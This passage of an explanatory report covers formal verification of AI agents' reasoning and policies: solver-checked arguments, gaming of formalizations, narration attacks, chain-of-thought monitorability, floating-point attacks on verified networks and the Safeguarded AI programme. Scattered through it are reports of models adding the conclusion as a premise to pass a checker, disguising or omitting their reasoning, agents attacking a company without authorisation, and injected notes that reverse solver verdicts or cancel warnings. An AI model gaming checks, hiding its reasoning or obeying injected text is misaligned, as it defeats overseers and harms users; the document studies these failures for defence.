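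The checker then adds the negation of the conclusion, $\neg\,\mathrm{MayPay}(r)$, and passes all four formulas to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. This program determines whether formulas that mix logic with arithmetic can all be true at once. These four can't, because 40 is less than 50, so the refund needs no approval and the agent may pay it, which contradicts the added formula. The conclusion therefore follows from the premises.

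Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, automated this method with the solver Z3 and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their program handles each step of an argument as follows:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses symbols from earlier steps where it can and adds new ones where it must. If several attempts fail, the program labels the step "untranslatable".
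2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts what the program has already established. If it does, the label is "contradiction".
3. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the formula follows from what is established. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source documents and common sense. The solver discards any that conflict with earlier formulas. If the step still doesn't follow, the label is "ungrounded".

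An argument passes only if every step does. A step that contradicts the premises is easy to confuse with one that is ungrounded. In one example, the program has the premise that a person born in 2005 is at most 18 in 2023. The right label for the claim "at most 15" is "ungrounded", because both statements can be true, although Feng and colleagues write that the claim would contradict the premise.

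They tested the method on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ) and US tax law questions (SARA). All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

On the logic puzzles, a pass is good evidence that the answer is correct. On the biomedical questions it is weak evidence, since an answer that passes is only 3 percentage points more likely to be correct than any other answer. Most correct answers also fail the check. On tax law, only about one correct answer in six passed, so an agent allowed to act only on verified arguments would rarely act.

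Most failed arguments contained an ungrounded step. When Feng's team switched off the search for premises, pass rates fell to between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent, because people and language models leave much of an argument unstated. But the premises the program adds can be wrong. A second language model judged that 4 to 13 per cent of the premises attributed to a source, depending on the dataset, were not supported by that source.

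### Valid arguments for wrong actions

Suppose an attacker wants a refund of £400, which needs approval, and plants a false amount of £40 in the email. The agent writes the same argument as before and approves the refund, but the shop's payment system pays out £400. The formulas are identical to those in the honest case, so the solver accepts them. Asking a second model whether the premise comes from the source wouldn't help, because the email does give the amount as £40.

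This is one of four ways in which the agent's reasoning can fail.

| Failure | In the refund case | Can the solver detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | The refund is £60, but the agent still concludes that it needs no approval | Yes |
| False premise | The email says £40, but the refund is £400 | Only if another premise contradicts it |
| Mistranslation | The policy excludes customers who have already had a refund this month, but the formula omits the exception | No |
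| Argument that didn't produce the action | The agent pays because hidden text told it to, and the argument is an afterthought | No |

A checker can reduce the risk of a false premise by comparing it with a source the attacker can't change, such as the shop's payment records. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, make this comparison an explicit part of their definition of a correct explanation. Their agent answers questions about computer programs, and its explanation is correct if two implications hold:

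$$\text{code}\Rightarrow\text{agent's claims},\qquad \text{agent's claims}\Rightarrow\text{property to prove}$$

Sistla's team checked only whether the agent's claims about the code, if true, are enough to prove its answer. They left checking whether the claims are true to future work, although software for analysing code could supply the facts.

In the first experiment, the agent had to explain 20 bugs in which a program uses a variable before giving it a value. A proof needs three facts: the variable has no value at one place, its contents flow to another place, and the program uses them there. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. A language model then extracted the facts, and a logic program checked whether they formed a proof.

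With one extraction per explanation, the checker confirmed 18 of the 88, mainly because the model had left out facts in the explanation. Combining the facts from five extractions raised this to 36. At least one explanation passed for 13 of the 20 bugs. None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, but with so small a sample, the true rate at which invalid explanations pass could be as high as about 22 per cent. Each extra extraction also gives an invented fact another chance to complete a false proof, because a proof of this kind needs only certain facts to be present. Sistla and colleagues nevertheless consider combining extractions safe in practice.

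In the second experiment, the agent judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing. It got 8 of 20 pairs wrong, and the checker caught 6 of these errors. One pair involved functions named "has_value" and "IsEmpty", which the agent assumed from common programming conventions were exact opposites. The checker treats functions with different names as different unless it has proof otherwise, so it rejected the answer. For the same reason, it also rejected three of the agent's correct answers. Sistla's team chose 15 of the 20 pairs because their method could represent them fully, so the method would probably do worse on ordinary code.

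### Training agents to reason in solver programs

In these systems the agent reasons in English and another program translates the result. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trained agents to write solver programs themselves. The agent writes a complete program, runs it in Z3, reads the result or the error message, and revises the program until it is ready to answer.

To claim that a conclusion follows, the agent must show that the premises are consistent with each other and that adding the negation of the conclusion makes them inconsistent. Without the first condition, an agent could prove anything from contradictory premises. If the refund formulas set the amount to both 40 and 400, the solver would find them inconsistent whatever conclusion it was testing.

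The training examples came from a teacher model that tried each problem several times without seeing the answer. The researchers kept an attempt as an example to imitate if it reached the right answer and included a program that ran, represented the problem and wasn't trivial. They then used direct preference optimisation, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, to make such attempts more likely than those that failed or reached the right answer with weak formal support.

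The evaluation covered three sizes of Qwen model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. Each table cell gives the percentages before and after training.

| Model size | Correct answers | All four attempts correct | Solver runs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6 → 97.0 | 64.1 → 91.7 | 41.3 → 19.0 |
| 9 billion | 94.8 → 97.7 | 85.8 → 93.4 | 26.0 → 14.4 |
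| 27 billion | 99.1 → 99.5 | 97.7 → 98.6 | 16.9 → 5.5 |

The smallest model improved most, mainly by becoming more consistent. Before training, it solved 97.0 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts, but it couldn't do so reliably. The trained models also used proof by contradiction more often. The share of solver runs that found the formulas inconsistent, as such a proof requires, rose from 12 to 35 per cent for the smallest model and from 25 to 49 per cent for the largest.

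Ganguly and colleagues caution that a solver can't check whether a program represents the problem the user meant. They measure how much of the problem's content appears in the program, but a program can include every name and number and still reverse a rule. Most tasks have no reference translation to compare the program with, and no general procedure can decide whether two formulas of first-order logic mean the same thing.

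A developer who looks only at answer accuracy can also miss a change in the requirements for training examples. In one test on five hard benchmarks, the researchers stopped requiring that the programs in those examples represent the problem and be non-trivial, and accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 58.3 per cent.

### Whether models game the translation

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could make the proof easier by mistranslating the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behaviour on 303 logic problems. The models wrote their proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Kim's team counted an error as gaming only if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have.

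When a model wrote everything in one pass, the researchers found no systematic gaming. They ordered the models to prove a given answer, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of cases instead of forcing a proof. Of 124 wrong answers the researchers examined, 95 rested on a faithful translation. The hint did raise the share of wrong answers with an unfaithful translation from 16 to 35 per cent, but the 35 per cent was only 17 cases.

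A second design separated the two tasks. The model first translated the problem and then had to prove the conclusion without altering the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding premises, most often the conclusion itself. In the refund example, this would mean adding "the agent may pay this refund" as a premise. A simple comparison of the translation before and after the proof step reveals the change.

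DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the locked translation, but some of its translations were already wrong. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion follows only if those Olympics took place in Tokyo, which the problem did not state. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, although it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the proof trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the language model that Kim's team used to check for errors missed the mistake. Conclusions about how rare gaming is depend on such a judge, so Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some unfaithful translations.

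### Losing a correct verdict on the way to the user

Even if the solver answers the right question correctly, the language model that usually reports the result could misstate it. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this reporting step separately in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave five open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) a logical formula and a verified verdict on whether it could be satisfied. Each model only had to restate the verdict and say what it meant. An attacker could place text inside the formula or in a note beside it, but couldn't tamper with the solver.

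The models almost always reported correctly when there was no attack, but gave the opposite conclusion in 61 per cent of 480 trials with one. Rates ranged from 28 per cent for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91 per cent for gpt-oss-20B. The most successful attack text, a note that contained no command, had a rate of 71 per cent.

In more than half of the successful attacks, the model restated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that compares only the restated verdict with the solver's output misses these failures. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor must read both the verified verdict and the final conclusion to catch every reversal.

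A stronger system prompt, which warned the model not to trust the formula or the notes, reduced the rate from 61 to 14 per cent. An attacker who knew about the warning and wrote a note to cancel it succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The complete remedy is to have an ordinary program, instead of the language model, convert the verdict into the answer. In the refund case, the program would print "within policy" whenever the solver confirms that the agent may pay. This works only for questions whose answer depends on the verdict alone, and it doesn't correct a false amount, because the proof relies on the formula being right.

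### Whether the reasoning drives the action

Researchers call an agent's written reasoning its chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A checker doesn't always need faithful reasoning. If the refund argument is valid, its premises are true and its translation is correct, the policy allows the payment regardless of why the agent chose it. But an unfaithful argument gives no reason to expect the agent to follow the policy next time, and a checker can't use it to detect hidden text that is steering the agent.

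Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Testers add a cue that changes the answer, such as a hint in the prompt, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation it performs while writing, although the words don't describe that computation. Testers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance drops as it should.
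- The model may encode information in its choice of words. Testers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact wording mattered.

Models often fail the cue test. Huang and Deng cite earlier work in which reasoning models disclosed the real cause of their answer as little as 25 per cent of the time for some kinds of hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples of models departing from a source text to which they had to stay faithful. Claude usually argued that the source was misinformation before giving an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o usually discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned that it was departing from the source. A solver might accept Claude's argument, but GPT-4o's text contained no argument for the departure that a solver could check.

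Written reasoning may also be incomplete. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) examined reasoning text elicited from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, and found that the model works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. The study acknowledges that such text may be a justification after the fact. A checker like VeriCoT would have to fill the gaps with its own premises, and could verify an argument that the model never made.

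Developers' own reports, which Davies and Bearman compare, suggest that the newest models are harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' and that Astra can solve many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra also succeeds much more often than its predecessors when told to change or disguise its reasoning. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after controlling for the length of the reasoning, and describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than past models'. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

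Written reasoning can still be useful despite these findings. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. A monitor can succeed if the reasoning reveals bad plans often enough, but a proof about what caused an action would need the reasoning to be faithful in that particular case.

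### Training a model to pass the check

A developer can also use the checker's verdict as a training signal. The model may then learn to reason better or to write arguments that pass the check more easily, just as a policy may learn the surface features of its training attacks.

Feng's results give some evidence that training on verified arguments improves reasoning. Feng trained a small Qwen model first on verified arguments, then on pairs of arguments in which one passed verification and the other failed. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 21.8 to 27.8 per cent and the share of correct answers from 47.5 to 51.8 per cent. On the biomedical questions, the first stage raised the share of correct answers from 77.4 to 79.7 per cent. The second stage, which directly rewards passing, raised the pass rate from 22.9 to 26.8 per cent, but the share of correct answers slipped to 79.4 per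 cent.

Feng and colleagues showed Claude the checker's error messages and let it revise failed arguments, which raised the pass rate on the logic puzzles from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent. About 78 per cent of the arguments that passed only after revision had the correct answer, compared with 94 per cent of those that passed at the first attempt. A pass after feedback was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was correct. On the biomedical questions, however, about 93 per cent of the revised arguments had the correct answer, compared with 84 per cent of the original ones, so feedback doesn't always weaken the check.

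Sequent-Prover's gains are stronger evidence for such training, but its examples had to reach a known correct answer as well as satisfy the solver. An email assistant's tasks often have no known correct answer, so a model that learned to invent convenient premises could score as well as one that reasoned correctly. Kim's finding that gaming is rare doesn't rule this out, because that study tested existing models without training them to satisfy the checker.

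The evidence against checking written reasoning comes mainly from training that penalises what a model writes. Davies and Bearman cite experiments by Baker and colleagues to argue that penalising specific content in the reasoning pushes a model to hide its intentions while continuing the behaviour. They also cite Skaf and colleagues, who found that models can learn to encode their reasoning when training supervises it.

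Rewarding valid proofs differs from penalizing forbidden thoughts. In Sequent-Prover, the agent uses the solver's result to reach its answer, so a better program can directly improve the answer. If a refund agent can issue refunds without relying on its written argument, a better argument need not improve its decisions, and training may improve only the text. To detect this, Davies and Bearman recommend testing for all three kinds of unfaithfulness before and after a model's final training. No leading developer yet publishes the full set of results.

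## What every proof leaves assumed

The refund checker accepted a false amount because a solver reasons from premises and can't tell whether they are true. Proofs about robots and aircraft also rest on premises that nobody has proved. A certificate is therefore a conditional statement. The proved property keeps people safe if four conditions hold:

1. The specification captures what we want.
2. The environment behaves as it does in the model.
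3. The inputs mean what we take them to mean.
4. The running system matches the one the verifier analysed.

If a condition fails, the theorem is still true, but the system may do harm anyway. Let $p_i$ be the probability that condition $i$ fails during a run. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4$$

Suppose a proof rules out collisions for a robot, but the floor is more slippery than the model allows in 1 run in 500, and the distance sensor misreads in 1 run in 1,000. If the proof's other assumptions always hold, the robot collides in at most 3 runs in 1,000. These rates have to come from measurements, and they apply only to ordinary use, because an attacker who pours oil on the floor can make it too slippery in every run.

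### Proving the wrong property

A small mistake can reverse the meaning of a specification. Marzari and colleagues define $Y$ as the set of unsafe outputs. But in their example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, they set $Y$ to the outputs where left or right scores higher than forward, which are the safe ones. Their text makes the intention clear, and most readers would not notice the mistake. A verifier that applied both definitions as written would approve a robot that always drives into the obstacle and reject one that always turns.

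Trying out a specification on behaviour already known to be good or bad can catch this kind of error. It is harder to notice what a specification leaves out. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to clear Friday. If $C'$ is the set of calendar entries after the run, the obvious specification is

$$\forall e\in C':\ \mathrm{day}(e)\ne\text{Friday}$$

An agent that deletes every calendar entry without telling anyone meets the specification, even if one entry was a hospital appointment and another was a meeting with twelve guests. The developer can add a rule that the agent must notify guests. A rule to spare important appointments is harder to write, because calendars have no field for importance, and whether an appointment matters may depend on facts the user never wrote down.

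"Harmful" is just as hard to define. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme of the same name, suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. If $H$ is the harmful outcome, such a specification might read

$$\Pr(H\mid\text{agent acts})-\Pr(H\mid\text{agent does nothing})\le\varepsilon$$

The comparison avoids blaming the agent for harm that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to define $H$. An agent that never acts also passes automatically, even if its job was to send flood warnings.

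The choice of $H$ and $\varepsilon$ also determines which risks people bear. Ammann wants the people affected to help make that choice, and the programme has sought research on how to combine their preferences. She expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will then have to check especially carefully.

### Slippery floors and people

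The robot from the earlier braking example travels at 3 metres per second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. If it brakes 2 metres from any stationary obstacle, a verifier that assumes this stopping distance can prove that the robot never hits one. On a wet floor that halves its deceleration, the robot needs 3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 1.7 metres per second.

The designer can widen the model to include wet floors. The old proof then fails, and the robot has to brake 3 metres away, even on dry floors. Adding possibilities to the model tends to make the robot more cautious.

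People are harder to model than floors because they choose where to go. On a dry floor the robot takes one second to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must start braking when they are at least 3 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the person runs at 5 metres per second, the distance rises to 6.5 metres, and a robot that keeps that far from everyone can't cross a busy hall. Assuming that people only walk makes the robot useful, but the guarantee no longer holds if a child runs towards it. Seshia and colleagues note in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that for a partly self-driving car, even the number of people and vehicles nearby may be uncertain.

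The plan for Ammann's programme includes monitors that check during operation whether observations fit the model. On the wet floor, the robot would lose only half the expected speed in the first tenth of a second of braking, and a monitor could detect this. But by then the robot would have 1.7 metres left and need 2.7 metres to stop. A monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch while the robot still has room to stop, for example by gently testing the brakes at the start of the run.

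### Pedestrians and pixels

A self-driving car's specification might be "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake". Braking is easy to express in logic because it is one of the car's commands. But the camera supplies only a grid of colour values, so a formal version would have to define the set of all grids that show a pedestrian, including people in raincoats, pushing bicycles or half hidden behind vans. Nobody knows a rule that picks out exactly those grids. If someone did, the car could use it instead of a network trained on examples.

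Researchers often use a small neighbourhood of one labelled photograph instead. In the competition problems on vision transformers, for example, each colour value could change by at most 1/255. But if a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a pale wall, some values at the edge of the coat may change by more than 100/255. The new picture looks the same to a human but is far outside the neighbourhood. The proof therefore covers one photograph with faint noise added, but almost no other pictures of the same person.

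A second network could define what counts as a pedestrian. A verifier might then prove that the two networks agree, but both could fail to detect the same person.

A third option is to leave images out of the proof. The designer assumes that the detector reports every pedestrian's distance to within half a metre, then proves that the car brakes in time whenever this is true. This gives the detector's developers a precise target, but they can only test, not prove, that the detector meets it. The diffusion attack described earlier breaks the assumption by erasing a pedestrian from the camera image, and the car would then drive on without contradicting the proof.

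### Rounding errors in verified networks

Many verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. Different software may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to attack image classifiers. They hardened the networks with adversarial training, then checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. Their attack has three steps:

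1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies that no permitted change alters its classification. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted version of this image that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Make random changes of about two ten-millionths to its pixels until rounding errors tip the network into the wrong answer.

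Researchers computed the same network in five ways using the PyTorch software library, and for each they found misclassified images that the verifier had ruled out. They had to find the images separately for each version because the versions round numbers differently.

Almost any classifier has borderline images. Let $m(x)$ be the network's smallest margin over all permitted changes to image $x$. It is positive for an image that the network classifies robustly and negative for one it gets wrong. As the first image gradually turns into the second, $m$ changes continuously, so it passes through every small positive value before reaching zero, including values smaller than the rounding error.

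Few ordinary images lie that close to the edge, so rounding probably matters little for a robot with clear margins and no attacker. The danger is greater if the attacker also supplies the network. Suppose the margin for braking contains the sum

$$100{,}000{,}000+1-100{,}000{,}000$$

and the network then subtracts 0.5. With exact arithmetic the sum is 1, the margin is 0.5, and the robot brakes. A computer that keeps about seven digits and adds from left to right loses the 1 at the first addition. It gets a sum of 0 and a margin of −0.5, so the robot drives on. Another computer that combines the two large numbers first gets the exact answer. A developer who verifies the network with exact arithmetic and tests it on the second computer would find nothing wrong, but the robot would crash if it ran on the first.

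In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding in a verifier's solver to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. Jia and Rinard likewise misled CROWN, an incomplete verifier, by choosing a network's structure and weights. Such attacks threaten anyone who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier has approved it.

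Jia and Rinard reject makeshift fixes, such as adjusting the verifier's settings, and recommend modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, either exactly or with safe limits on the error. Quantised networks are another solution because they avoid floating-point arithmetic. Some verifiers already widen their bounds to allow for rounding, but Jia and Rinard point out that nobody had yet studied how well this works for the faster, less accurate methods that some software uses.

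One way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on such programs, because the usual file formats for networks leave out number types and optimisations. These verifiers don't scale well to large networks. Verifiers that ignore such details can handle more than a million neurons for some robustness properties, so the developer of a large network may have to accept a proof about an idealised version of it.

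Errors in the verifiers can also go unnoticed. If one tool reports that a network is safe and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers of a verification competition can't tell whether the report is right. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) therefore provides test problems with hidden counterexamples. A tool that reports a network as safe on any of these problems is wrong, but a tool that passes may still have other faults.

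### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more capable AI on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that others can check. They argue that tests aren't enough, partly because an AI might recognise a test and behave differently.

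Their world model has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty: chances whose probabilities are known, and chances whose probabilities are not. A simple way to do this is to use a whole set $W$ of possible models and require that

$$\max_{w\in W}\Pr_w(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

If a valve fails between 1 and 3 per cent of the time, the certificate must hold for every rate in that range. The guarantee applies to the real world only if the set of models $W$ contains one that predicts outcomes at least as bad as the real ones. But if $W$ is too broad, no useful policy can be certified. Much of the dispute is about whether any $W$ can be both broad enough and narrow enough for a complicated world.

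Tegmark and Omohundro made bolder claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They imagine chips that run only certified AI programs and DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Critics object that such proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their check could rule out certain design faults, but not a defective transistor, and it didn't show that the rover would land safely.

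Predicting harm to people would require far more detailed models. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do damage. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, comparing the demand for such models to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker welcomes AI tools that write verified software but denies that they can replace work on AI safety. He or she also thinks that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

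One reply is that a proof about DNA doesn't have to predict what happens in a body. It could instead show that a synthesis machine rejects every sequence that isn't on an approved list, a property that can be stated exactly. But researchers then couldn't make anything new without approval. Biologists would also still have to judge which sequences are safe to list, and the proof wouldn't cover that harder question.

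Defenders of formal verification accept many of the specific objections and agree that the rarity of formal methods in industry is some evidence of their difficulty. But they expect attackers to get stronger and AI to get much better at mathematics, which would make proofs more necessary and easier to produce.

A Google DeepMind project supports the claim that verification can take a lot of work. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that a team and its AI agents verified the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal. They described the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's processes in Lean, then wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to show that the compiled program follows its specification. Verifying the compiled program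 instead of the source code also ruled out errors introduced during compilation.

The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the Signal project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. Tom's Hardware reports that the proof of a C compiler took six years, though that was a different task. The Signal proof assumes that the real processor matches its description in Lean, and it does not stop a user from sending a secret to the wrong contact. It is good evidence that AI can speed up proofs about exactly specified software, but not that anyone can model a city or a body.

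### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-documented attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its funding as £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is now its technical adviser, and Ammann directs it.

The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its proposed actions. By 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

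In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the next funding round for applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish.

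Cybersecurity is now the first area of application. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for attacking them. The current programme is due to end in late 2027.

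In practice, this change brings the programme closer to the kind of work its critics welcome, but ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. She also says it is an open question how much the programme can rely on AI agents to do the work, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

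### What researchers can prove today

The table gives examples of claims that researchers can prove now, claims they can prove only about a model of the environment, and claims that nobody can yet state formally.

| Kind of claim | Example | Assumption or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Provable now | The robot never chooses "forward" for any lidar reading within 5 cm of a given one | The sensor is accurate to 5 cm, and the deployed network matches the verified one |
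| Provable now | The verified parts of Signal's compiled encryption code meet their specification | The processor matches its formal description |
| Provable on a model | A robot that brakes 2 metres from a stationary obstacle never hits it | The floor gives as much grip as the model assumes |
| Provable on a model | Four networks finish the factory's jobs with a probability of 58 per cent | The model's transition probabilities are right |
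| Not yet statable | The car brakes for every pedestrian | No formula defines "pedestrian" over pixels |
| Not yet statable | The email assistant does what its user meant | No formula captures what a user means |

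## Using a verifier's findings to train the policy

Even when a verifier can't prove a policy safe, a developer can use its findings in training. The verifier may return a counterexample, which shows where the policy fails, or a bound on how badly the policy could fail. In counterexample-guided training, the developer verifies the policy, extracts the failing states, retrains the policy on them and verifies it again. In certified training, the verifier's worst-case bound is part of the loss, so training improves the bound directly.

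Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while ordinary adversarial training minimises a lower bound. Counterexample-guided training, like adversarial training, trains the policy on specific failures, but a verifier can find failures that an attack search misses, and the process can end with a proof that the policy meets its specification.

### Two training signals for the braking policy

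The braking policy from the earlier example brakes when its margin, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.2$, is positive. For distances $x$ from 0.8 to 1.2, the true margin is 0.3, but the interval bound is only −0.1.

An attack search over these distances finds a margin of 0.3 everywhere. A complete verifier also finds no counterexample, so counterexample-guided training leaves the policy unchanged.

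Certified training does change the policy. If $\underline m$ is the lower bound on the margin, a suitable loss is

$$L=\max(0,\,-\underline m)$$

which is 0.1 at the start and falls to zero once the bound reaches zero. Changing the constant in the policy from −0.2 to −0.05 raises the bound to $0.8-0.7-0.05=0.05$. Interval bounds alone now prove that the policy brakes throughout the range, so the policy has become easier to verify. It has also become safer outside the range. At a distance of 0.1 the old policy drove on, while the new one has a margin of 0.05 and brakes.

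After training, the policy brakes more readily everywhere, because the new constant adds 0.15 to the margin at every distance. On a real robot, some of the extra braking would happen when the way was clear. The old policy already braked throughout the range, so training changed it only because the bound was loose. A tighter bound would avoid the extra braking. If the verifier splits the range in half, the old policy's interval bound is 0.1 on each half, and the loss is zero before training begins.

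### Retraining from the states before a failure

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, built a counterexample loop for decision-tree policies, which take a single action throughout each box-shaped region of states. The loop has four steps:

1. The verifier starts from the box of all possible starting states and cuts it along the tree's boundaries. It computes where the environment moves each piece, cuts the results again, and continues until a piece leaves the safe set or 200 steps have passed.
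2. If a piece leaves the safe set, the program takes the violating part and runs the environment's equations backwards through the recorded actions. This gives a region of earlier states from which the policy goes on to fail.
3. PPO, the algorithm that trained the original tree, retrains it. Half of the training episodes start in the regions from step 2 and half start normally.
4. The verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one only if it does well enough in verification.

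Running backwards from a failure helps because a policy can learn little from a state in which the pole has already fallen. Ten steps earlier, a different action might still keep it upright.

If $\mathcal D_0$ is the normal distribution of starting states and $\hat{\mathcal B}$ the set of failing regions, the training episodes start from the mixture

$$\mathcal D=(1-p)\,\mathcal D_0+\frac{p}{|\hat{\mathcal B}|}\sum_{b\in\hat{\mathcal B}}\mathcal U(b),\qquad p=0.5$$

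where $\mathcal U(b)$ picks a state uniformly from region $b$. With four failing regions, each supplies an eighth of the episodes, however small it is. Ordinary training might never visit a region that covers a millionth of the starting states. The normal episodes keep the policy from forgetting what it already does well.

König and colleagues tested the loop on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the policy must keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart on its track. In MountainCarContinuous, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough energy to reach the top of a valley within 200 steps. A failure in the second task shows only at the end of the run but may result from the first few actions, so the program traces it back to the start.

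To measure the effect of the counterexamples, the researchers also ran the loop with only normal starting states. The verifier still decided which retrained policies to keep.

| Measure | Before | Loop with counterexamples | Loop without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, mean verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, runs proved safe for all 200 steps | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
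| CartPole, mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, starting positions proved to reach the goal | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar, runs proved for every starting position | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Counterexamples made training faster on CartPole. With them, the loop reached 85 verified steps after two rounds instead of ten. Each round used only 100,000 steps of experience, compared with 50 million for the original training. But the loop without counterexamples achieved about three-quarters of the final gain, so much of the benefit came from further training and from using the verifier to select among the results. The final figures may understate the advantage of counterexamples, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with them and 26 of the 48 without, and those runs count only the steps verified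 before that point.

The evidence on MountainCar is weaker. In 42 of the 60 paired runs, both versions ended with a full proof. In 11 pairs only the version with counterexamples did, and in 4 only the other version did, a difference that could be due to chance.

CartPole gives one point for every step until the policy fails, so the fall in return means that the retrained policies fail earlier on average. They are provably safe for more steps at the start of a run but fail more often later on. König and colleagues think this is because the retraining episodes end at step 200, while the return covers up to 500 steps. Retraining did not reward the policy for leaving the cart in a good position for step 201.

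### High returns with hidden failures

Results from the same verifier show that a good average return is weak evidence of safety. König's team chose six CartPole trees with returns of at least 490 out of 500, three trained with VIPER and three with the method used for VESPA. The verifier couldn't prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27.

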